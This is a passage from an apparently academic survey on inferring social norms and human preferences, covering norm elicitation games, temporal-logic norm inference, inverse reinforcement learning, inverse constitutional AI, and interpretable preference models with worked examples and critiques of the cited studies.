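where $\pi(a)$ is the money the player gets from the action, $V$ is how much the player values that money, and $\gamma$ is how much the player cares about acting appropriately. (This $\gamma$ is a weight, not a discount factor.) The weights come from a conditional logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

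$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{u(b)}}.$$

Across several experiments, players were willing to give up roughly \$5 to take an appropriate action rather than an inappropriate one.

The ratings can explain why people behave differently in games with the same payoffs. *Eliciting Social Norms*, a replication study of the method, describes a pair of games that Krupka and Weber compared. In the standard game the dictator gives money away, and in the "bully" version the dictator can also take money from the other person. Suppose each point of rating is worth \$2.50 to a player who can end up with either \$9 or \$5 out of \$10. If keeping \$9 has a rating of −0.4 and an even split has a rating of 1, the two options are worth \$8 and \$7.50, so the player probably keeps the \$9. If getting \$9 means taking money, its rating might fall to −0.9. That option is then worth only \$6.75, so the player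 is more likely to choose the even split.

The ratings seem fairly robust. König-Kersting varied the instructions and incentives in two online experiments with more than 1,200 participants and found very similar patterns of answers. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that ratings were stable across dictators, recipients and uninvolved people.

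The method does not test whether people's preferences are conditional, because $\gamma$ stays the same whatever a player believes about others' compliance. Krupka and Weber chose the dictator game partly because the other person makes no move for the dictator to predict. Researchers also have to list the actions for people to rate, so the method won't find a rule that nobody thinks to ask about.

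### Writing a norm as a formula

A robot may have to infer people's norms by watching them work, without a list of questions to ask them. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) describe a program that searches for an explicit rule to explain the behaviour it observes, which they call norm inference. The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines simple statements about a state with words such as "and" and "not" and four operators for time. $X p$ means that $p$ is true at the next step, $G p$ that it is true now and at every later step, and $F p$ that it is true now or at some later step. $p \; U \; q$ means that $q$ will eventually be true and $p$ will be true until then.

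The program needs to measure how badly a path breaks a formula. It imagines deleting steps from the path until the rest satisfies the formula, and looks for the cheapest set of steps to delete. Deleting step $t$ costs $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is again a discount factor. The violation cost is the lowest total:

$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(s_0, s_1, \dots) = \min_{D} \sum_{t \in D} \gamma^t,$$

where $D$ is any set of steps whose deletion makes the path satisfy the formula $\varphi$.

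Suppose a cleaner avoids a waxed floor except at step 3. Deleting that step is enough to satisfy the formula "never step on the wax", and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the cost is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. A low cost alone is weak evidence, since some formulas are satisfied by almost any behaviour, so the program subtracts the cost for someone who moves at random. If a random walker spends a quarter of the time on the wax, the expected cost is $0.25 / (1 - 0.9) = 2.5$. Here are the results for four candidate formulas, where $w$ means "on the wax".

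| Formula | Cost for the cleaner | Cost for a random walker | Difference | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G \neg w$ (never on the wax) | 0.73 | 2.5 | −1.77 | 3 |
| $F w$ (on the wax at some point) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $G(w \vee \neg w)$ (always on the wax or off it) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $G \neg w \wedge G(w \vee \neg w)$ | 0.73 | 2.5 | −1.77 | 9 |

The program looks for formulas that are short and have a very negative difference. It keeps a formula if no other does better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. This rules out the last two rows but keeps $F w$, which is very short, though useless. The program can't try every formula, so it uses genetic programming, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the best candidates so far.

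The violation cost mostly measures how long a violation lasts, so blocking a doorway for a minute counts as worse than a single punch. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge in related work that real moral norms probably don't work this way, and think the method could use other measures.

### Norms that depend on the past

One reason to use such formulas is that a norm's requirements may depend on what happened earlier. The reward functions in standard IRL have the Markov property, so each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give a three-state example in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* where no such reward function captures the norm.

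We can picture their example as a guard who has to check a north gate and a south gate in turn, passing through a hall each time. The guard has to leave the hall by the exit opposite the gate the guard just checked, but the state records only where the guard is now.

In the hall, the long-run values of the two exits are

$$Q(\text{south}) = R(\text{hall}, \text{south}) + \gamma V(\text{south gate}),$$
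$$Q(\text{north}) = R(\text{hall}, \text{north}) + \gamma V(\text{north gate}).$$

Neither expression depends on where the guard came from. If $Q(\text{south})$ and $Q(\text{north})$ differ, the best policy is to take the exit with the larger value every time, so the guard never goes to the other gate. If they are equal, alternating is one of the best policies, but so is always taking the same exit. So no reward function of this kind can make alternating better than breaking the rule.

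Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the guard takes the south exit with probability $q$, the long-run share of wrong choices is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The first term is the share of choices in which the guard came from the south gate and goes back there, and the second is the same for the north gate. The total is lowest at $q = 1/2$, where the guard is still wrong half the time.

### The consent experiment

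Kasenberg and colleagues tested a similar problem in a simulation of a robot that looks after a sick person. At each step the robot either gives care or doesn't. The person occasionally gives consent or withdraws it, each with a probability of 10% per step, and the robot should give care only if the latest signal was consent. In LTL, the norm is

$$G\big((\text{given} \to (X\,\text{care}\;\,U\;\,\text{withdrawn})) \wedge (\text{withdrawn} \to (\neg X\,\text{care}\;\,U\;\,\text{given}))\big).$$

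In each of 500 trials, a program that already had this formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and the researchers tested the policy that maximised that function. In every trial, this policy was wrong in 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

The researchers attribute this to the missing history, but their experiment is less convincing than the three-state proof because the state in the simulation also records whether the robot gave care at the previous step. A robot could therefore satisfy the norm without any further memory by obeying any signal it receives and otherwise repeating its last action. A reward of 1 for each action that fits this rule, and 0 for any other, would make following the rule the best policy.

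The IRL program could not learn that reward function because its rewards depended only on the state, with one feature for each of the six states. The robot's action affects only the record of care in the next state, and the next signal is random, so under any such reward the same action is best in every state. The best policy is therefore always to give care or never to give it. Either policy would be wrong about half the time, which matches the results. Rewards for actions would have solved this problem, but not very safely, because a robot that relies on its last action as a reminder would repeat a single mistake until the next signal.

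The experiment also didn't test whether norm inference could do better. Kasenberg and colleagues say their program could find the consent formula in principle but would take a long time because the formula is so complex.

### Can the history be added to the state?

An ordinary reward function works if the designer adds the missing information to the state, such as the last gate the guard visited. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, but argue that designers who don't yet know the norm also don't know which information to add. Someone who knows that the last signal of consent matters has already worked out most of the norm.

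A program has to choose what to record, because if it recorded everything, it would hardly ever see the same history twice and could not learn from repetition. With three possibilities at each step (consent, withdrawal or no signal), the number of possible histories grows to about 200 trillion after 30 steps.

Norm inference instead adds memory as needed. The program translates each candidate formula into an automaton, a simple machine that has a finite number of internal states and updates its current state at every step. For the guard, the automaton only has to record which gate came last. The program then combines the automaton's state with the state of the world, and the Markov property holds again in this larger set of states.

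This is a good reply to someone who assumes that the right state is always available, but it doesn't show that logic is better than other methods. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that other programs could learn what to remember along with the reward, perhaps using a recurrent neural network, though people would find the result harder to interpret. Norm inference also needs a designer to supply the basic statements, such as "consent given", and no formula can mention consent if the designer leaves it out.

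For norms that don't depend on the past, IRL may be enough. Biancacci's master's thesis, *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*, studied agents that share a resource and have a norm of private areas. Adversarial IRL recovered a policy that followed the norm. To predict where the norm applied, Biancacci also inferred a reward function from an agent that did not follow it and subtracted that agent's rewards from those of the norm followers. Comparing people with and without a norm is a sensible way to separate the norm from the preferences both groups share. But potential shaping can also make two reward functions differ at single steps, so not every difference comes from the norm.

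### Finding a formula where there is no norm

Kasenberg and colleagues also tried the reverse test, applying norm inference to an agent that only pursues rewards. They gave each square of a 4 by 4 grid a random reward and worked out the best policy. The agent demonstrated this policy for 30 runs of 30 steps, and each move had a 20% chance of going in a wrong direction. The program searched for formulas about which squares the agent visited, and a second agent tried to obey each formula it found. In many of the 50 trials, the second agent earned nearly as much reward as the first.

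This makes sense because an agent that heads for the best square and stays there behaves much like one that follows the rule "always be in this square". The researchers compare the method to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Treating it this way may be enough to predict what it does, even if it has neither.

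But the test also shows that a good formula is not evidence of a norm, since the grid's agent had no community and nobody expected anything of it. Comparing behaviour with random behaviour doesn't separate norms from preferences, because people who are doing what they like also behave very differently from random walkers. Applied to café customers, the program could return "always add milk", which is a preference, as readily as "always queue", which is a norm.

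### Weights for conflicting norms

People often have to break one norm to follow another. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, assume that the norms are already known and infer their relative importance. Each norm $\varphi_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and an agent tries to minimise the weighted sum of violation costs:

$$\text{Viol}(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, \text{Viol}_{\varphi_i}(\tau).$$

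For any set of weights, the program can calculate the probability that an agent would take each action if it usually, but not always, chose the one with the lowest expected cost. It compares these probabilities $Q$ with the demonstrator's behaviour $P$ using the relative entropy, $\sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$, which is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they differ. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity over the states the demonstrator visits.

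Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a 3 by 3 grid. One norm was to be in the good square at the top left, and the other was to stay out of the bad square directly between it and the start. Depending on the weights, the best policy was to go straight through the bad square, take a short detour, take a long detour, or give up on the good square. The candidate norms also included two false ones, each the opposite of a real one.

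| Best policy | True weights (reach good, avoid bad) | Inferred weights (reach good, avoid bad) | Inferred weights of the false norms (avoid good, stay in bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| Short detour | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Long detour | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Give up | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the inferred weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, but the weights were sometimes far off. In the first row, the norms were equally important, but the program gave one twice the weight of the other. These demonstrations can't determine the weights more precisely, because the agent goes straight through whenever the weight on avoiding the bad square is less than about 1.82 times the weight on the other norm. To narrow this range, an observer would have to see the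 agent in other conflicts, such as one with a longer detour.

In the last row, the demonstrator cared a little about reaching the good square but never tried, because the risk of entering the bad one was too great. The program gave no weight to the norm of reaching the good square and inferred a weak norm against entering it. Similarly, someone who never visits a sick friend because of the risk of infection could look like someone who thinks visiting is wrong.

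The calculation time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical for real systems.

### Inferring the rules of a group

These experiments all had a single demonstrator. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, instead consider a newcomer to a group, who assumes that everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. The newcomer can then combine evidence from different people and look for moments when they act against their own interests.

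The simulated agents pick apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Agents have territories, and some have roles such as farmer or cleaner. The possible norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations with a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

For each possible norm $\nu$, the newcomer updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

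$$P(\nu \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \nu)\, P(\nu).$$

To calculate $P(\text{actions} \mid \nu)$, the newcomer works out how agents would plan if they wanted apples and followed the norm. Suppose it starts with a 5% belief in the norm against taking apples from other territories. It then sees a hungry agent walk past such an apple, which agents do 90% of the time if the norm exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each such observation triples the odds that the norm exists, so five of them raise the belief to 93%. If a sixth agent takes the apple, the odds fall by a factor of seven and the belief drops to 65%.

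In the main experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, of which the agents followed five. By the end, it had identified 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence, but only 32% of the norms it was this confident about were real. When the agents followed just one norm, only 6% were real.

Many of the mistakes came from inferring a norm from behaviour that had another cause. For instance, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because it never saw agents move under those conditions. In fact, the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. The newcomer also learned overlapping versions of the same rule with different pollution levels, since it judged each norm as if it were the only one. It underestimated a real obligation, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had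 to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer's average belief in that obligation was only 0.4.

In another experiment, three newcomers started with no existing norms to learn. They tried out possible norms, saw each other apparently complying, and came to share a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. A mistaken belief that a rule exists can become true this way, because agents who believe in the rule start to follow it. The agents had a built-in dislike of breaking rules they believed in, but they could not reproach each other, so the rules depended only on what they believed others were doing.

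### Is whatever everyone does obligatory?

The earlier searches over formulas were practical only in small worlds. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) uses a much simpler procedure. In each state, the program treats an action as obligatory if every demonstrator takes it, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if none do.

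They tested this in a simulated supermarket with 437 positions. A program trained by reinforcement learning gave 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket. Of the 349 positions that were accessible and not next to the baskets, the program recorded an obligatory action in 278. A learner that kept to the obligatory and permitted actions completed the task nearly every time from the start of its training. Without these restrictions, it needed about 1,500 rounds of practice to become reliable. Maximum-entropy IRL took about 50 hours to learn a reward function for the same task.

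The program also looked for broader obligations by comparing two complete shopping trips. It found the places that both trips passed through and noted what had changed between them. From this it inferred four obligations: to get a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave the shop.

This is mostly wrong as a description of the supermarket's norms. The simulation has twelve actual norms, including rules against shoplifting, bumping into people and leaving a cart unattended. None of them covers which way to walk across an empty floor, so most of the 278 "obligations" must just describe the demonstrator's usual route. Only one of the four broader obligations, paying, resembles a norm. The actual rule is against leaving with unpaid food, so a customer who finds nothing to buy doesn't have to pay. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action recorded as obligatory may just be the best one available.

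Here is what their procedure would conclude in some other situations.

| What people do | What the program records | What the norm is |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the shorter aisle | The shorter aisle is obligatory | Either aisle is fine |
| Everyone pays except one thief | Paying and not paying are both permitted | Paying is obligatory |
| Nobody happens to walk backwards | Walking backwards is forbidden | There is no norm |

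More demonstrators would help distinguish arbitrary habits from norms. If one shopper in ten takes the longer aisle, there is only about a 0.5% chance that 50 shoppers will all take the shorter one. But more demonstrators don't help when everyone has the same preference, and adding them raises the chance that one is a thief. The procedure assumes that all demonstrators follow the norms, so a violation doesn't gradually lower confidence in a norm the way it does in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method.

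The assumption is much more reasonable as a precaution for a robot. A robot that does only what law-abiding shoppers have done will not break the shop's rules, as long as its actions always have the expected results. It loses little by treating a harmless shortcut as forbidden. It would cause more trouble if it enforced the inferred "obligations" on customers, or told a customer that they must walk north past the cheese.

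### Values and norms behind the same offer

Even when an observer knows that norms play a part, it can be hard to tell how large a part. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, examined this in the ultimatum game. A proposer demands a share of 1,000 units of money, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The researchers simulated proposers whose demand is

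$$d = w\, d_{\text{values}} + (1 - w)\, d_{\text{norm}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{values}}$ depends on how much the proposer values wealth over fairness, $d_{\text{norm}}$ is what the proposer thinks responders regard as normal, based on their past replies, and $w$ is the weight on the proposer's own values.

A proposer who demands 600 may want 600 and ignore the norm, or may want 640, think 560 is normal, and give the two equal weight. An observer who knew the formula and tried every combination of values and weights found an average of 69.2 combinations that fitted the demands in the first few rounds equally well. With more rounds, only about 60% of the estimates settled on a single combination. The simulated proposers followed the formula exactly, so an observer of real people would probably do worse.

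The ambiguity shrinks when responders' replies change what the proposer thinks is normal. If a responder accepts the 600 and there have been no rejections, the proposer's idea of a normal demand moves to 800, halfway between 600 and the whole 1,000. The proposer who ignores the norm demands 600 again, while the other now demands 720.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore let the observer ask questions. Without questions, 57.4% of the estimates were unique after ten rounds. Asking for further demands and accepting or rejecting them raised this to 86.7%, with an average of 8.2 questions. Asking what the proposer would have demanded if an earlier reply had been different raised it to 83.5%, with an average of only 1.8 questions. Much like Bicchieri's question about telling the truth among liars, these questions test whether someone's choice changes when their expectations of others change.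 The simulated proposers could answer perfectly, but the researchers warn that real people may struggle to remember what they thought was normal several rounds ago.

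## How can learned numbers be turned into written principles, and do the principles give the same decisions?

In norm inference, a designer must supply basic statements, such as "consent given", before a program can combine them into formulas. Language models can generate these statements, so researchers also use the models to describe preferences in ordinary language, for example "choose the more concise answer" or "this person values privacy".

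A written principle may describe the choices in a dataset, the scores of a trained reward model, or one person's preferences, and it can be accurate for one of these but not another. For example, "favours relationships" may accurately describe a reward model built on Gemma but not the people who labelled its training data.

### Compressing comparisons into a constitution

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with a dataset of judgements and look for the constitution $c$ that lets a language model $M$ reproduce as many of them as possible:

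$$\max_c \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the labellers' choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices $M$ makes when its instructions include the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match.

Nobody can try every possible list of principles, so the program generates candidates and tests them. It shows a language model one comparison at a time, including the labeller's choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so the program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random. For each comparison, a language model then judges each remaining principle separately, deciding whether it favours the first answer, favours the second, or isn't relevant. The program drops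 principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons or that don't help to predict the labellers' choices. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly, and keeps the top few.

This ranking favors principles that apply to many comparisons. In a dataset of 500 comparisons, a principle that is relevant to 200 and correct on 130 of them scores 60 (130 correct minus 70 wrong). One that is relevant to 60 and correct on 55 scores 50, although it is far more reliable when it applies.

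A high agreement score may have little to do with the principles, because a language model may pick the preferred answer without them. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general requests, GPT-4o agreed with the labellers about as often without a constitution as with one. To test the principles' effect, Findeis and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers, which reversed the preferences in the data. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the swapped choices. With a constitution based on 65 of these comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the choices in 65 other swapped comparisons. The principles changed its decisions but didn't fully capture the reversed preferences, since reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts would have matched about 73%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

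The method explains the data, and it can find patterns that few labellers would defend. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on thousands of comparisons from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, and PRISM is a collection of conversations, many on controversial topics, with about 1,400 people. The principle applied to 97% of the comparisons in each and matched 57% to 58% of the choices. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the choices it covered in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

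These figures don't show that anyone was following the principle, because longer answers are often more thorough too. Small datasets make the problem worse. Findeis and colleagues had 30 comparisons for one group of PRISM participants who shared a region of birth, and they used all 30 to write the constitution. The principles suggested that this group liked concise answers, but other explanations might have fitted just as well. The researchers warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice.

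### Describing the answers before looking at the choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) also explain datasets, but they first ignore the labels and look at how the two answers in each comparison differ. They call these differences the dataset's measurable preferences. If both answers always take the same political line, for example, the dataset can't show which line the labellers prefer. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer the labellers chose.

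The method begins with an embedding of each answer, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents the difference between them. A sparse autoencoder then converts this list into 32 features, of which about four are active for any one comparison. (This differs from the autoencoder that Zhang and colleagues built into a reward model, because it uses only the texts and not a reward model's internal activity.)

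Next, a language model looks at five pairs of answers in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues discard the feature if these verdicts don't correlate with its activity. For each feature $j$ that remains, they fit

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

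where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_j$ is the feature's activity and $\ell$ is the difference in length. A positive $\beta_j$ means that labellers tend to choose the answer with more of the feature when the lengths are equal.

Some datasets contain opposite preferences. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. In the HH-RLHF dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, which causes the pooling problems described earlier.

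Movva and colleagues used the description of refusals to improve a reward model. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the described feature was most active and trained the model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities didn't change measurably. The feature had therefore identified comparisons that were training the model to favour unsafe answers.

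Another feature shows why a description needs checking against examples. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. "Stay on topic" would therefore be a better principle than "avoid mentioning sustainability", and the two lead to opposite decisions when someone asks how to reduce the energy a house uses.

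The features capture much, but not all, of what predicts choices. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Averaged over datasets, the features reached 0.672 and an ordinary reward model 0.766. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of the four active features matched the reason the labeller had written down, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. These matches are better evidence about labellers' reasons than prediction alone, though people may misreport why they chose something.

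Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other requests with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. Accuracy, an important reason for preferring an answer, is therefore probably missing from the features this method lists, even if labellers put it first.

### Testing a description on the reward model

A reward model can score any number of edited answers, so we can test a description of its scoring directly. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a language model to explain a particular reward model's scores.

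The researchers start with pairs of answers that the reward model has scored. GPT-4o suggests features that might explain why one answer scored higher, and the researchers train a smaller language model, the explainer, to produce similar suggestions. The explainer then proposes several features for each new pair. Another language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. The researchers then train the explainer again to prefer suggestions whose edits changed both scores as expected over those that didn't.

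In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the suggested feature is answering directly before giving any context. The lower-scoring answer opened with the biology of cattle. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the higher-scoring answer's conclusion after its explanation lowered that answer's score from 7.1 to 5.8. The feature passed because both scores changed in the expected direction.

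Besides making the answer direct, the first edit made it clearer, because the original was muddled about whether cattle have wings. The double rewriting in *RATE* was designed to cancel side effects like this. Instead, He and colleagues rely on asking for small edits, which two language models rated above 9 out of 10 on average for changing the feature and preserving the rest.

The table shows results for one version of the explainer and one reward model, FsfairX. The prediction results measure how well a language model could predict which of two answers would score higher, given only the feature and the answers.

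| Source of the features | Pass when added | Pass when removed | Pass both | Predict the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without further training | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer after learning from the checks | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, 82% to 92% of the features predicted the higher-scoring answer, but only 38% to 48% passed both checks. A feature can easily distinguish the two answers without affecting the score.

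Passing both checks is also a fairly low standard, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. An edit that moved the score at random would go the right way half the time, so if the two edits were independent, a quarter of irrelevant features would pass both. Reporting how far each edit moved the score compared with the original gap between the answers would be more informative.

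He and colleagues also looked for features that the reward model favoured when people preferred the other answer, including padding, polished language and confident wording. They added such features to rejected answers, trained the reward models on the new comparisons, and tested them on a benchmark of similar shortcuts. One reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the feature descriptions account for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

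These principles describe the trained reward model, which may differ from the labellers. If labellers preferred answers with headings because those answers were better in other ways, the reward model may have learned to score answers higher just for having headings. The principle "Favours headings" would then pass both checks but wrongly describe what the labellers preferred.

### One person's preferences along named dimensions

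To describe one person, a program has to work with very few choices. An embedding may contain thousands of numbers, and twenty choices can't determine a weight for each. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, reduce the problem to about ten dimensions with names that people can understand. Their method has five stages:

1. Take pairs of options from a domain such as films, some similar and some very different.
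2. Ask a language model for reasons why someone might choose each option. The program doesn't use anyone's actual choices at this stage.
3. Have a language model condense the reasons into named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends.
4. Have a language model compare options on each dimension, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to these verdicts to give every option a score.
5. For each dimension, find the direction in the embedding space that best predicts those scores.

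The last stage connects the words to the numbers by fitting one weight $\theta_k$ for each dimension $k$ to a person's choices. The program uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a utility gap of $\sum_k \theta_k u_k$, where $u_k = v_k \cdot (\phi(a) - \phi(a'))$ measures how much more of dimension $k$ option $a$ has than option $a'$. Here $\phi(a)$ is the embedding of option $a$, and $v_k$ is the direction for dimension $k$.

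Suppose a viewer has weights of 0.8 for emotional depth and 0.3 for action. If one film has 2 units more emotional depth than a second film and 1 unit less action, the utility gap is $1.6 - 0.3 = 1.3$, so the viewer picks the first film about 79% of the time.

A language model chose the dimensions, so they reflect its predictions of what people care about. The ten film dimensions include humour, suspense and visual spectacle, but not a favourite actor. They can therefore represent someone who watches anything with a particular actor only through the kinds of film that actor makes.

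Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. For one group in each study, the researchers predicted each choice from the person's other 19, using a model with either the ten named dimensions or ten random directions in the same embedding space. The named dimensions were more accurate than the random directions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

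Random directions are a weak baseline, so the researchers also tested the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. Predictions from the named dimensions were more accurate than predictions from these directions for dilemmas, and about equally accurate for films. Putting the preferences into words therefore didn't reduce accuracy in either study, but for films the gain over random directions doesn't depend on the names.

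### When people correct the description

The other participants could also correct the program. After each choice, it showed three statements about what the choice implied, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". Some participants could only keep or remove each statement. Others could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

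The program averages these responses into a set of reported weights $\bar\theta$ and then minimises

$$-\log L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the person's choices. The second term keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person reported. The larger $\mu$ is, the more the reports count compared with the choices.

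At the end, participants saw two summaries of their preferences and rated which was better on a six-point scale. One summary came from a model that used their corrections, and the other came from a model that used only their choices. In the table, a positive rating favours the summary with the corrections, and changes in accuracy are relative to the named dimensions without corrections.

| Task | Type of correction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Average rating |
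|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

For films, people who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the corrected summaries, but the corrections didn't improve prediction (it fell by 0.7 points, which is small enough to be chance). Someone who has just confirmed several times that they love suspense may well like a summary that repeats it, whether or not suspense explains what they choose to watch. So the fact that someone approves of a description of themselves is not enough to show that it is accurate.

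The gap is wider than it appears in the table. The researchers chose the values of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ behind these accuracy figures after the experiment and tested them on participants whose data they had not used to choose them. The summaries people saw came from models with larger values of $\mu$, set in advance. With those values, the corrections changed accuracy for films by 0.1 and 0.5 points, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. For dilemmas, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points, and only the first was statistically reliable.

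The corrections may still be right. A person may sincerely want to watch more serious films but keep picking comedies after work. Their choices would then better predict tonight's film, though the correction may better reflect what they want a recommendation system to suggest. The experiment can't separate this from people simply agreeing with their own earlier answers.

Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. As more came in, the predictions with and without corrections converged.

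### A list without a rule for combining it

The weights in Movva and colleagues' regressions and in the personal models measure how much each feature matters. A constitution usually has no weights, and even a list with weights doesn't include a rule for using them when principles conflict.

For example, someone might ask about taking two medicines together. Answer A is short and friendly, while Answer B is long and rather stiff but warns that the combination is dangerous. Three principles are relevant: be concise (weight 0.5), be friendly (0.4) and warn of serious risks (1.2).

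| Rule for combining the principles | Calculation | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two principles for A, one for B | A |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for A, 1.2 for B | B |
| Strict priority for the strongest principle | The strongest, at 1.2, favours B | B |

The weighted sum and strict priority both pick B here, but they can give different decisions. Suppose A also uses plainer language, and a fourth principle favors plainer language with a weight of 0.4. The weighted sum is then 1.3 for A and 1.2 for B, so it picks A. Strict priority still picks B, because no number of minor advantages can outweigh the warning.

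The rules also imply different patterns in the original data. If the weights come from a Bradley-Terry model, the utility gap of 0.3 in the three-principle case means that labellers would pick B only 57% of the time, whereas under strict priority they would always pick it. A reader who sees only the sentences "be concise", "be friendly" and "warn of serious risks" can't tell how often the labellers picked B.

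### How much the executor matters

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much difference the missing rule makes in practice. In their setup, a discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator model marks which answer, if any, each principle favours, and an executor combines those verdicts into a decision. The executor may be a simple rule such as majority vote, or a language model that reads the whole constitution and both answers and chooses between them directly.

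Two of their measures apply to a single principle. Coverage is the share of comparisons to which it applies, and accuracy is the share of those on which it favours the answer that the labeller chose. The earlier principle that was relevant to 200 of 500 comparisons and right about 130 has a coverage of 40% and an accuracy of 65%. For a whole constitution with executor $E$, reconstruction accuracy is the share of all $n$ comparisons on which the final decision $\hat y_i^{(E)}$ matches the labeller's choice $y_i$, and executor agreement is the share on which two executors decide alike:

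$$RA(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(E)} = y_i\big], \qquad \text{Agr}(E,E') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(E)} = \hat y_i^{(E')}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

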